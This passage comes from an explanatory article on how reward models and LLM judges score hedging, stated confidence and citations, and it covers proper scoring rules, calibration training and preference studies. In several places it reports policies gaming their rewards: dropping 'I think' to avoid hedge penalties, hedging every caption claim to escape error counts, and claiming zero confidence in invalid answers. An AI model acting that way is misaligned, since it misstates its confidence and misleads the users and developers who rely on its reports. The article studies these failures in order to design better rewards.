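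A rough calculation shows how much the wording is worth as evidence. Suppose a rater sees one strengthened answer and one hedged answer, and exactly one of them is correct. If the two answers are otherwise independent, the odds that the strengthened one is correct are

$$\frac{0.53 \times 0.68}{0.32 \times 0.47} \approx 2.4$$

or about 71%. The OpenAssistant reward model scored strengthened openings 2.68 points above hedged ones, which corresponds to odds of almost 15 to 1. The two figures come from different questions, so the comparison is loose, but the penalty looks several times larger than the difference in accuracy would justify.

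The studies differ in whether they can separate a bias against hedges from a reasonable guess about quality.

| Study | What it compared | Correctness held fixed? | Did the judge have the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Answers written in different tones | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues, preference data | Different answers to one prompt | No | Not supplied by the study |
| Zhou and colleagues, reward model | Openings with no answer | Not applicable | No |
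| Leng and colleagues | One answer with two confidence scores | Yes | No |
| EMBER, question answering | One answer with and without markers | Yes | Yes |
| Fein and colleagues | One answer with and without a hedge | Yes, when comparing the two versions | Only if the model knew it |

Even with correctness held fixed, a judge's preference for confident answers may be reasonable. A judge that can't tell whether an answer is right can treat a stated confidence of 9 out of 10 as evidence that it is, which could explain the preference that Leng and colleagues measured. This explanation doesn't apply to the question-answering part of EMBER, where the judge has the correct answer and a hedge adds no information about correctness. Most of the LLM judges still marked correct answers down for hedging.

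Fein and colleagues also compared the questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first with those on which it didn't. A model that scored hedging sensibly would favor the hedged version of an answer more often when it hadn't ranked that answer first. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred the direct version of the correct answer 99.8% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 98.7% when it hadn't. AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA is again the exception, with 84.6% and 23.5%, so a reward model's preference for directness can depend on whether it ranked the correct answer first.

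In a related test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and checked whether each model favored higher labels on the questions it got right. The correlation was 0.35 for the best model and almost zero for DeBERTa, so the models' preference for confident answers is only weakly related to whether they got the question right.

Penalizing hedges because they often accompany wrong answers has a more basic problem. Deleting "I think" from a wrong answer removes the warning but leaves the answer wrong. In a longer version of the Marvin game, players gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one and got nothing for looking it up. At the 32% accuracy of hedged answers, players would lose an average of 0.36 points per question by relying on Marvin, so a hedge that prompts them to look up the answer prevents that loss. A low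 score for the answer may be fair, but if the reward model penalizes the hedge itself, the policy can avoid the penalty by dropping "I think", which is much easier than learning the right answer.

How useful a hedge is depends on whether the hedged answer is wrong. When Marvin hedged only his wrong answers, players made the right decision in 97% of rounds. That figure excludes the lowest-scoring fifth of participants, whom the researchers removed to filter out careless ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found a similar benefit when experimenters hedged only an AI partner's errors. People accepted 34% of those errors instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct statements hardly changed (74% against 79%).

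The partner's own hedges, which followed its internal uncertainty, did less well. Of its 42 hedges, 13 fell on correct statements. Acceptance dropped by 16 points on the errors it flagged and by 18 points on correct statements, and neither change was statistically significant. Hedges like these make people generally more cautious without helping them find the mistakes. Penalizing badly placed hedges would be reasonable, but a reward model that marks down nearly every hedge doesn't distinguish them from well-placed ones.

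Misplaced confidence may also do more lasting damage than misplaced doubt. In two further versions of the game, Marvin made five calibration mistakes in the first 20 rounds and none in the remaining 30. Players who saw confident wrong answers made the right decision in 76% of the miscalibrated rounds and 86% of the calibrated ones. Players who saw hedged correct answers did worse at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%. Each version had only 25 participants.

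### From the score to the policy

If reward models penalize hedges, training against them should produce policies that hedge less. Comparisons of models before and after RLHF mostly fit this prediction. Zhou and colleagues found that the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 produced more hedges than strengtheners when prompted to express certainty, while the RLHF versions did the reverse. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering common-sense questions. The ratings were spread out before preference training and clustered near the top afterwards. In Leng and colleagues' own training runs, standard RLHF generally made models more accurate but made their stated confidence less predictive of whether they were right.

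Later work suggests the habit persisted. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Ulmer and colleagues that models favor helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and so use few hedges. Such findings describe finished models, so they can't show how much of the habit came from the reward model.

Training against a reward model that is biased against hedging does not always make a policy more confident. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against Skywork-Llama-8B, which had one of the strongest biases against hedging in the tests by Fein and colleagues. After 600 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy's stated confidence and accuracy were still at their starting levels. The starting model had already gone through instruction tuning, which may have removed most of its hedges.

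Confidence rose only when the researchers subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and gave fewer correct answers to open-ended trivia questions, though its multiple-choice accuracy did not fall. According to the paper, the penalty pushed the policy toward other features that the reward model scores highly. The length penalty on hedging phrases may also have contributed. The smaller of the two penalties subtracted four points per 100 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), so a ten-token hedge would lose 0.4 points in addition to what the reward model itself takes off for hedging.

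## Scoring stated confidence against the truth

A developer could reward hedging to correct an overconfident model, or penalize it to correct an underconfident one. Neither change makes the model's stated confidence more accurate, because a phrase gets the same reward whether the claim is true or false. Suppose a policy can open with "The answer is" or "I think the answer is", and each opening adds a fixed amount to the reward. The opening that adds more is then the better choice on every question, however likely the answer is to be correct. A separate reward for correct answers doesn't help, because the amount for each opening stays the same.

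The KL penalty preserves very little of the variation. Suppose the starting model answers directly 90% of the time when it knows the answer and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If a bonus for directness multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 148 in both cases, the same factor as for the rewarded phrase in the earlier example, the policy answers directly 99.9% of the time when it knows and 94% of the time when it doesn't. Readers can then learn almost nothing from the policy's tone about whether to trust it, although the starting model's tone was a good guide.

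### Proper scoring rules

A score that improves calibration has to depend on whether the answer was right. Glenn Brier published the best-known example in a weather journal in 1950. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is correct and *q* the confidence that the model states. Let *c* be 1 if the answer turns out to be correct and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the squared gap (*q* − *c*)², and lower is better. Its expected value is

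$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, so the best choice is to state the true probability, *q* = *p*. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain gap between *q* and *c*, the expected penalty for a model with a 60% chance of being right would be 0.6 − 0.2*q*. This is smallest at *q* = 1, so the model would do best by claiming certainty.

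Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Developers usually train such models with one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, a method known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Under that reward a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge. The new method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model give an answer and then a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

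$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

and its expected value simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, it works out as follows.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | −0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bluffing costs the model 0.16 points. Disowning the answer by stating zero confidence costs it all 0.36, so hedging everything doesn't pay either.

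### A bonus for sounding sure

Now suppose the developer also treats confidence as a matter of style and adds a bonus of 0.4*q*. The expected reward for the same answer becomes

$$0.36 - (q-0.6)^2 + 0.4q$$

Its slope is −2(*q* − 0.6) + 0.4, which is zero at *q* = 0.8. The model now does best by claiming 80% confidence in an answer that is right 60% of the time. In general, a bonus of *b* times *q* moves the best stated confidence to

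$$q^* = \min\left(1,\; p + \tfrac{b}{2}\right)$$

When *b* is 0.4, the model should state 30% confidence if its chance of being right is 10%, and 100% confidence if its chance is 80% or more. When *b* is 2, it should state 100% confidence in every answer.

A developer could easily miss this, because the model's accuracy could hold steady while its confidence became less and less reliable. Below the cap, the best attainable reward is (*p* + *b*/2)², which still rises with *p*, so the reward encourages finding the right answer as much as before.

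A reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores adds a bonus of this kind, so adding its score to RLCR's reward would probably inflate confidence. Multiplying the Brier term by a weight *k* shrinks the inflation to *b*/(2*k*) but doesn't remove it. A penalty for confidence makes the model underconfident. Stated confidence therefore can't be scored as style, because any reward that rises or falls with it regardless of the truth moves stated confidence away from the true probability.

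### Why the rule must be bounded

RLCR rewards both correctness and calibration, and these could conflict because a model can achieve perfect calibration by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Damani and colleagues prove that RLCR doesn't reward this strategy. For any answer, the reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the one most likely to be correct earns the highest reward.

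Their proof covers any reward of the form *λc* − *S*(*q*, *c*), where *λ* is the payment for a correct answer and *S* is the loss under a proper scoring rule. With honest confidence, the expected reward is

$$W(p) = \lambda p - p\,S(p,1) - (1-p)\,S(p,0)$$

The model should prefer likelier answers only if *W* never falls as *p* rises. Its slope is *λ* − [*S*(*p*, 1) − *S*(*p*, 0)]. The terms for the change in stated confidence cancel, because honest confidence is already the best choice. The condition is therefore

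$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

The left side is the extra calibration loss from being right rather than wrong after stating confidence *p*. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a correct answer is enough. The condition also means the weight *k* can't exceed the reward for a correct answer.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it fails the condition. Its penalty is −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, and the difference between the two grows without limit as *q* approaches zero. If a correct answer earns one point, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a nonsense answer with zero confidence gets 0. The honest answer has the higher expected reward only when its chance of being right is above roughly 65%.

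Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game. A model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw, but it could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. The version trained with the Brier score predicted 34.4% of draws correctly. The version trained with the logarithmic score gave the invalid answer almost every time, so it had zero accuracy and perfect calibration.

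The failure isn't inevitable. A model trained with the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, kept answering and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. But a model trained on the same questions with only the Brier score, and no reward for correctness, learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

### How well it works

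The main experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. To create uncertainty, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer two-thirds of the HotpotQA training questions. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten bands of stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A calibration error of 0.37 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 37 percentage points on average.

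In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) later ran RLCR on three models to compare it with their own method. They trained the models on mathematics and tested them on several mathematics benchmarks. The table compares RLCR with training for correctness alone.

| Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (Damani and colleagues) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
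| Six other datasets, same models | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics (Damani and colleagues) | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B (Lee and Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B (Lee and Lee) | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Mathematics, distilled Llama-8B (Lee and Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

RLCR improved calibration in every comparison. The gain came mostly from the reward, not from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-only model to do this analysis reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

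The effect on accuracy is less clear. The theorem describes the best possible policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Damani and colleagues reported a loss of less than a point of accuracy on the tasks they trained for, while Lee and Lee reported a loss of more than seven points on one model. Lee and Lee had a rival method to promote and used harder benchmarks, including competition problems, so their figures may overstate the loss, but a developer still can't assume that training for calibration will preserve accuracy.

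Calibration also transfers imperfectly. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's confidence was still off by 21 points on average, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question.

A low calibration error can be misleading too. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, the correctness-only model looked well calibrated because it claimed 85–100% confidence on everything and happened to be right about 90% of the time. A better check is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this happened 50% of the time for the correctness-only model, which is chance, and 69% of the time for the RLCR model.

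Lee and Lee's method tries to reduce the remaining overconfidence by having the model also state *r*, its confidence in its reasoning. A right answer loses points in proportion to (*q* − *r*)² and a wrong one in proportion to *r*². Calibration improved on all three models. However, the combined reward is no longer proper. If both penalties had a weight of 1, the model would score best by stating about 48% confidence in an answer with a 60% chance of being right. The method therefore pushes the model toward caution, which helps only while the model is overconfident.

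### From numbers to prose

RLCR scores a single confidence number for a single answer, but a paragraph about a patient or a historical event makes many claims and expresses doubt in phrases such as "most likely" or by listing alternatives. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) score what a reader believes after reading the text, rather than assigning a probability to each phrase.

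Suppose a doctor reads a note written by a language model and then puts 60% on the patient having condition A, 30% on B and 10% on C. The model is linguistically calibrated for this doctor if the forecasts the doctor makes from its notes are calibrated, so that conditions given 60% turn out to be correct 60% of the time. The definition is specific to a reader because another doctor might interpret the same words differently.

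The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. If condition A is correct, the forecast above earns ln 0.6, or about −0.51. A note that led the doctor to give A a probability of only 1% would earn about −4.6. The logarithmic score is safer here than in the guessing game because the model can't choose an easier event to be scored on. An empty or absurd note doesn't help the doctor find the true condition, so it earns a low score.

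In the first stage of training, the researchers sample many answers to the same request and ask another language model to merge them into one paragraph, with the confidence in each claim reflecting how often it appeared. If one band appears in 90% of the answers and another in 5%, the paragraph gives the first band a much higher probability. Fine-tuning on these paragraphs teaches the model to express doubt. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards paragraphs that lead to good forecasts on related questions taken from existing question-and-answer datasets.

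Band and colleagues applied this to Llama 2 7B. In both human and automated evaluations, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than versions tuned for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to writing biographies, a task the training hadn't included.

### Whether hedging words track confidence

A simpler method would be to look up each hedge in a table, reading "probably" as 70%, say, and apply the Brier score to that number. This would work only if a model used the same word at about the same level of confidence each time. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They required only that a model use "perhaps" consistently, even if it didn't use the word as people do.

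They estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and counting how many contradicted it. If two of ten samples did, the confidence was 80%. They then averaged these values over all sentences with a given hedge.

Within one dataset, the averages predicted a model's internal confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When they were applied to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a table of hedges built on one kind of question would often be wrong on another.

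The hedges also had similar values, even though the models' internal confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across datasets, but this may be because its average confidence varied so little from one hedge to the next.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a stable order across datasets, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A reader can therefore learn much less from which hedge these models use than from whether they hedge at all.

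The study measures consistency rather than truth, since a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten samples. It also used a general instruction to hedge when uncertain, so it doesn't show how consistently a model would use hedges after training with a reward like Band and colleagues'.

### Style at a fixed level of confidence

Readers' forecasts can show which wordings convey the same probability, and a developer can safely choose among those on style. But a style preference, such as one for brevity, can become a bonus for confidence if it also applies between wordings that convey different probabilities. "I'm about 60% sure the bridge opened in 1932" has nine words, and "The bridge opened in 1932" has five. If readers take the short version as certain and the date has a 60% chance of being right, the short version scores 0.16 lower on average under RLCR's reward. A length penalty of 0.05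 per word would lower the long version's score by 0.20 more than the short version's, so the model would get a higher total reward by leaving out its doubt.

The developer can prevent this by comparing each wording only with others that convey the same confidence. The best wording at each confidence level gets a style score of zero, and worse ones get negative scores. Style then no longer affects which level the model should choose, because a style score of zero is available at every level.

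### Deciding when to answer

Some users would rather have no answer than an unreliable one. But Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026), argue that common training objectives reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. A model that guesses on 100 questions, with a 10% chance of being right on each, will average ten points, while a model that answers "I don't know" to all of them will get none.

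The remedy is to penalize wrong answers according to how sure the user wants the model to be. The user states a target *t* in the prompt, such as 75%. A right answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), which is −3 at this target. The expected reward for answering is

$$\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when the chance of being right exceeds the target. A model with a 60% chance expects −0.6 from answering and should decline. With a 90% chance it expects 0.6.

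An earlier attempt to train one model for all targets failed, and the model behaved much the same whatever the target. He and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half of a group is right and half wrong. At a target of 50% the rewards are 1 and −1, and at 90% they are 1 and −9, but these steps turn both pairs into 1 and −1, which removes the heavier penalty. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and refusals can preserve any of it, and such groups were rare.

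He and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Penalties at targets near 100% then became large enough to dominate training, so they gradually scaled down all the rewards at high targets. This scaling doesn't change when answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. With a 4-billion-parameter model, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased refusals from about 19% to 49% of questions across eight benchmarks. Accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from about 68% to 81%, still about nine points below the 90% target.

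By the end of training, a right answer earned 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, where *t* is the target. If a model answers whenever its confidence *q* exceeds the target, then averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, it earns *q* − *q*²/2 for a right answer and −*q*²/2 for a wrong one. Both are exactly half of RLCR's reward. Rewarding calibrated confidence is therefore equivalent to rewarding good decisions for users with every possible target.

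A refusal, by contrast, shows only that the model's confidence was below one target. Damani and colleagues trained a comparison model that earned half a point for declining to answer. When they made it answer and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, compared with 0.03 for RLCR.

### Hedging to escape a penalty

Penalties for false claims can also make a model hedge too much. If "The awning is red" counts as an error when the awning is green, but "The awning is possibly red" doesn't, the model can avoid the penalty by hedging every claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes this exploit in a system that trains a model to write long image captions. A judge model compares each caption with a reference caption, checks every difference against the image and counts the errors on each side.

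One of the system's two defenses is an instruction to the judge to count a hedge as an error when the image is clear but allow it when the image is ambiguous. Scores for features that mix style and content should depend on the facts in this way.

The second defense scores hedging as style. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems", "around" and "hard to tell", along with alternatives such as "red or orange". Each caption gets one free hedge per 90 words, and the reward *R* then shrinks with every further one:

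$$R \leftarrow R \times e^{-0.1\,\max(0,\;n_{\text{hedges}} - n_{\text{free}})}$$

A 180-word caption with seven hedges has five too many and keeps about 61% of its reward. The deduction is the same whether the photograph is sharp or badly blurred.

This can encourage guessing. Under one of the system's two reward formulas, a caption scores 0.5 if it has as many errors as the reference. If the judge finds ten differences, one more major error lowers the score by 0.05, while one hedge over the limit lowers it by about 0.048. Suppose a sign is unreadable and the model has already reached the hedge limit. A guess that is wrong nine times out of ten would lower the score by 0.045 on average, slightly less than a justified "possibly" would.

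The penalty may still be useful as a patch. It is mild and doesn't punish occasional doubt, and most hedges about a sharp photograph are probably evasions. *ClaimDiff-RL* concedes that a model could learn to hedge in ways that the program doesn't detect. A proper scoring rule doesn't need a list of hedging phrases, because a model that understates its confidence loses reward however it phrases the doubt. But someone would have to work out how confident each claim in the caption sounds, which is much harder than counting phrases.

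### Questions without a checkable answer

All of these methods need something to check answers against. RLCR's training used exact matching and a program that verifies mathematics, Band and colleagues used questions with known answers, and He and colleagues worked mainly with verifiable questions.

When a judge model replaces the answer key, a proper scoring rule rewards accurate estimates of the judge's verdict rather than of the truth. If the judge accepts a popular misconception 90% of the time, a policy scores best by stating 90% confidence in it. Three experts checked about 300 labels from the judge model used in *ClaimDiff-RL* and found 87% of them correct. A policy trained on such labels could become very well calibrated to the judge and still be wrong about the images.

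Other questions have no correct answer to score confidence against. If someone asks whether to accept a job in another city, the answer may mention salaries and rents, and a developer can score the model's confidence in those figures. But no later event will show whether the advice "You should definitely take it" was 60% or 90% likely to be right. If the reward model scores firm advice higher, no calibration term limits that bonus, and the model being trained gets the most reward by sounding certain every time.

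## Rewarding the presence of citations and rewarding their support

A citation gives the reader something to check, even when a question has no answer key. Someone who doubts an answer about a drug dose can open the trial it cites. But raters don't always open the source, and most reward models and LLM judges receive only the text of the answer. A citation can therefore raise an answer's score when no one has checked whether the source supports the claim.

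### Five checks on a citation

Suppose an answer recommends 200 milligrams of a drug and attaches footnote 3. The footnote has to pass five checks before it gives the reader a good reason to believe the claim, and passing one check is little evidence that it will pass the next.

| Check | What the checker needs | How a citation that passes can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A marker is present | The answer | The reference list has no entry 3 |
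| The marker matches an entry | The answer | Entry 3 describes a trial that nobody ran |
| The source exists | A catalog or web search | The trial tested only 100 milligrams |
| The source supports the claim | The source's text, and a person or model to compare it with the claim | The trial had 12 patients and no control group |
| The source is reliable | Other evidence on the subject | The answer leaves out equally good trials that found no benefit |

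A short program can do the first two checks with very little computation. The third requires a search for every source, and an empty result doesn't prove that the source is invented, because catalogs have gaps and web pages disappear.

The fourth check takes far more work. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran it on about 780 of their 24,069 conversations between people and language models with web search. They collected more than 20,000 web documents, or about 26 per conversation, and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, pair each claim with its link and compare the claim with the page. They dropped any sample with a page they couldn't fetch. They say they checked so few conversations because pages were hard to collect and the model calls were expensive. A developer who wanted to reward support would have to repeat this work throughout training, because the policy keeps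 writing new answers with new citations.

The fifth check, judging whether a trial is reliable, takes no fixed amount of effort. It may require an hour with the trial's methods section or years of experience in the field.

A reward model that sees only the answer can perform the first two checks. It can only guess at the rest from how plausible the reference looks, unless it recognizes a famous paper from its training data.

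### What users' votes reward

Search Arena is a public website where a visitor asks a question, reads answers from two anonymous models that can search the web, and votes for one. Miroyan and colleagues collected 12,652 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025. They added features of the answers to a Bradley-Terry regression to see which were associated with winning. The number of citations had a coefficient of 0.209.

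For the conversations whose sources they had checked, they counted how many citations in each answer supported the claim, how many were irrelevant to it and how many contradicted it. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

Each feature is a normalized difference between the two answers, so one unit is probably close to a typical gap between two answers, not one citation. If two answers are otherwise equal, a one-unit lead in supporting citations gives a win probability of σ(0.285), or 57.1%. The same lead in irrelevant citations gives 56.8%.

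Normalizing can also hide a difference in how much each citation adds to the score. Suppose one unit is one standard deviation, equal to four supporting citations but only two irrelevant ones, because irrelevant ones are rarer. Each supporting citation would then add about 0.07 and each irrelevant one about 0.14. The near-equal coefficients show that both kinds go along with winning to a similar degree, but not that users value a single citation of each kind equally.

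Miroyan and colleagues call their analysis purely correlational, so it does not show that irrelevant citations cause people to vote for an answer. An answer that makes more claims tends to have more citations of every kind, and people may have voted for the extra claims.

The label "irrelevant" also covers more than unrelated pages, because the labeling model's instructions offered no category for a page that is on the right subject but doesn't support the claim. The researchers inspected the cases labeled irrelevant and found tangentially related sources, claims that departed subtly from the page, and invented connections. Users might well value a link to a related page. Even so, a reward model trained on such votes would learn very little about whether citations support the claims they accompany.

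Citation count had the largest effect when people asked for analysis and no significant effect when they asked for guidance, such as help with debugging. This may be because people who follow instructions soon find out whether they work, but have less evidence by which to judge an analysis.

### What researchers' votes reward

Votes from experts look different. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a similar site for questions about scientific literature. Its initial voters were 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications, who first completed an hour of training. For each question, the system retrieves passages from papers and gives the same set to two models, which write answers with citations. It also converts the answers to plain text to limit the influence of formatting.

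Zhao and colleagues used a language model, o4-mini, to sort the citations into two groups, one of which combined irrelevant and contradicting citations. The table shows their coefficients beside those from Search Arena, with the win probability for a one-unit lead.

| Feature | Search Arena | Win probability | SciArena | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting citations | 0.285 | 57.1% | 0.155 | 53.9% |
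| Irrelevant citations (SciArena: irrelevant or contradicting) | 0.273 | 56.8% | −0.154 | 46.2% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55.2% | 0.039 | 51.0% |
| Length | 0.334 | 58.3% | 0.141 | 53.5% |

Zhao and colleagues compare their coefficients directly with Search Arena's, which assumes that the two studies scaled their features the same way. The coefficients' sizes may not be comparable, but the change of sign for unsupported citations doesn't depend on the scale.

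Expertise is the obvious explanation, since a researcher who knows a paper can tell that it doesn't say what the answer claims, often without opening it. But the studies also used different labeling models, and SciArena's negative group includes contradicting citations, which Search Arena counted separately. SciArena's two models also worked from the same papers, so a difference between their answers was more likely to reflect how well they had used the papers than which papers they had found.

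The researchers may also have been voting against errors rather than bad citations. If an answer says that a trial tested 200 milligrams when the trial tested 100, the statement is false and the citation doesn't support it. Zhao and colleagues list conflict with the cited papers among the five most common failures in the answers they examined. Either way, these votes contain information about whether citations support the claims, which the Search Arena votes mostly lack.

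### Why estimates of a "citation effect" disagree

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found a negative effect of citation count. Increasing an answer's lead in citations by one standard deviation lowered its chance of winning by about 3.5 percentage points, while increasing its lead in source diversity by one standard deviation raised the chance by 1.8 points. Zhao and colleagues had found a small positive effect of citation count in data from the same site.

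Much of the disagreement may come from what each regression held constant. Hou and colleagues measured diversity as entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of an answer's citations that go to source *i*. An answer that cites eight papers once each has an entropy of 3. An answer that cites the same eight papers twice each has 16 citations, but its entropy is still 3. Once diversity is in the regression, the coefficient for count mainly compares answers like these two, so it measures the effect of citing the same sources again. Citing a ninth paper would raise both count and diversity.

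Zhao and colleagues examined count, support and length, so their coefficient for count combines the effect of new sources with that of repeated ones. Readers may like new sources and dislike repetition, in which case both results would be right.

Hou and colleagues also controlled for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival. A lead of one standard deviation in unique content raised an answer's chance of winning by 4.2 points. Answers with more content usually need more citations, so a regression that leaves out content may attribute its effect to the citations. Their statistical model also accounted for differences among the models that wrote the answers, the subjects and the types of question, and let some effects vary across them.

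The data differ as well. Hou and colleagues left out ties and any pair in which an answer had no citations, so their estimate can't show whether people prefer an answer with a few citations to one with none. It also covers 23 models, while Zhao and colleagues later reported on 47.

Neither estimate of the effect of citation count separates citations that support their claims from those that don't. In SciArena, supporting citations are associated with winning and non-supporting ones with losing, but a simple count adds them together. The estimated effect can therefore be close to zero even though both kinds matter, just as the average effect of hedging can be zero when every hedge changes the value of its answer.

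A developer who treated one of these coefficients as the value of a citation could do some harm. Adding 0.209 per unit to the reward would encourage padding. Subtracting from the reward for each citation, based on the negative estimate, would discourage writers from repeating a reference to show which source supports which sentence.

A second dataset gives some support to the pattern Hou and colleagues found. In ResearchQA, 31 annotators with PhD-level expertise made 169 usable comparisons between answers from two models. Diversity raised the chance of winning by 11.7 points and count lowered it by 6.5. But the confidence interval for count runs from −12.9 to almost zero, and the interval for diversity on SciArena nearly reaches zero too. Length had no significant effect on SciArena but added 21.4 points on ResearchQA, so even a control variable's effect can differ greatly between groups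 of experts.

### Judges that can't open the source

Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four LLM judges. The human annotators could open the cited sources, but the judges saw only the text. The table shows how many percentage points a one-standard-deviation increase in each SciArena feature added to an answer's chance of winning. Estimates marked "n.s." are not statistically significant.

| Judge | Source diversity | Citation count | Length |
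|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.78 | −3.55 | −1.21 (n.s.) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.47 | −2.07 | +10.13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.15 | +1.41 (n.s.) | +11.07 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.18 | −0.44 (n.s.) | +9.35 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.04 | −12.82 | −0.04 (n.s.) |

All four judges favored diverse sources more strongly than people did, but they differed in how they scored the number of citations. Skywork-Critic, the only one trained specifically to judge answers, had no length bias but heavily penalized answers with more citations. If the citations themselves cause that penalty, a policy trained on this judge's scores would learn to cite less without necessarily learning to cite well.

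The LLM judges also did badly at checking whether an answer's citation markers matched its reference list, which requires only the text. People penalized mismatches in ResearchQA answers, with a drop of 10.1 points per standard deviation, but Hou and colleagues found no comparable penalty from the judges. A developer would do better to check this with a program.

To test whether the references affected the judges' verdicts at all, Hou and colleagues altered the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and left the answer itself unchanged. They tried four alterations: changing every publication year to a future one, changing every year to a wrong past one, shuffling the words within each title, and swapping the web addresses among the references.

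The first three made every judge less likely to choose the altered answer, by between 5.9 and 20.1 points, so the references do affect their choices. But every judge penalized wrong past years more than future years, even though a paper from the future is impossible. Perhaps the wrong past years made many sources look out of date, and the judges were responding to age rather than to error.

Swapping the link addresses had the smallest effect, between 2 and 4 points, and was significant for only two judges. Yet this is the alteration that would send a reader who clicked a link to the wrong paper. Garbling a title, which a reader would notice at once, had a larger effect on the judges.

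LLM judges that can't see the sources also have trouble predicting experts' votes. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on 2,000 SciArena comparisons, and the best, o3, chose the expert's preferred answer 65.1% of the time. When a second expert judged a sample of the pairs, the two experts agreed 82% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a model that can't open a paper still has to rely on memory to tell whether the paper supports a claim.

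### Invented references

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six LLM judges for what they called authority bias. They had a judge choose between two answers. Then they had a language model add an invented source, such as a book with an author, year and page number, to one of the answers, and asked the judge again. They also repeated some comparisons unchanged, because judges don't always give the same verdict twice.

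| Judge | Same verdict on a plain repeat | Same verdict after the invented reference | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
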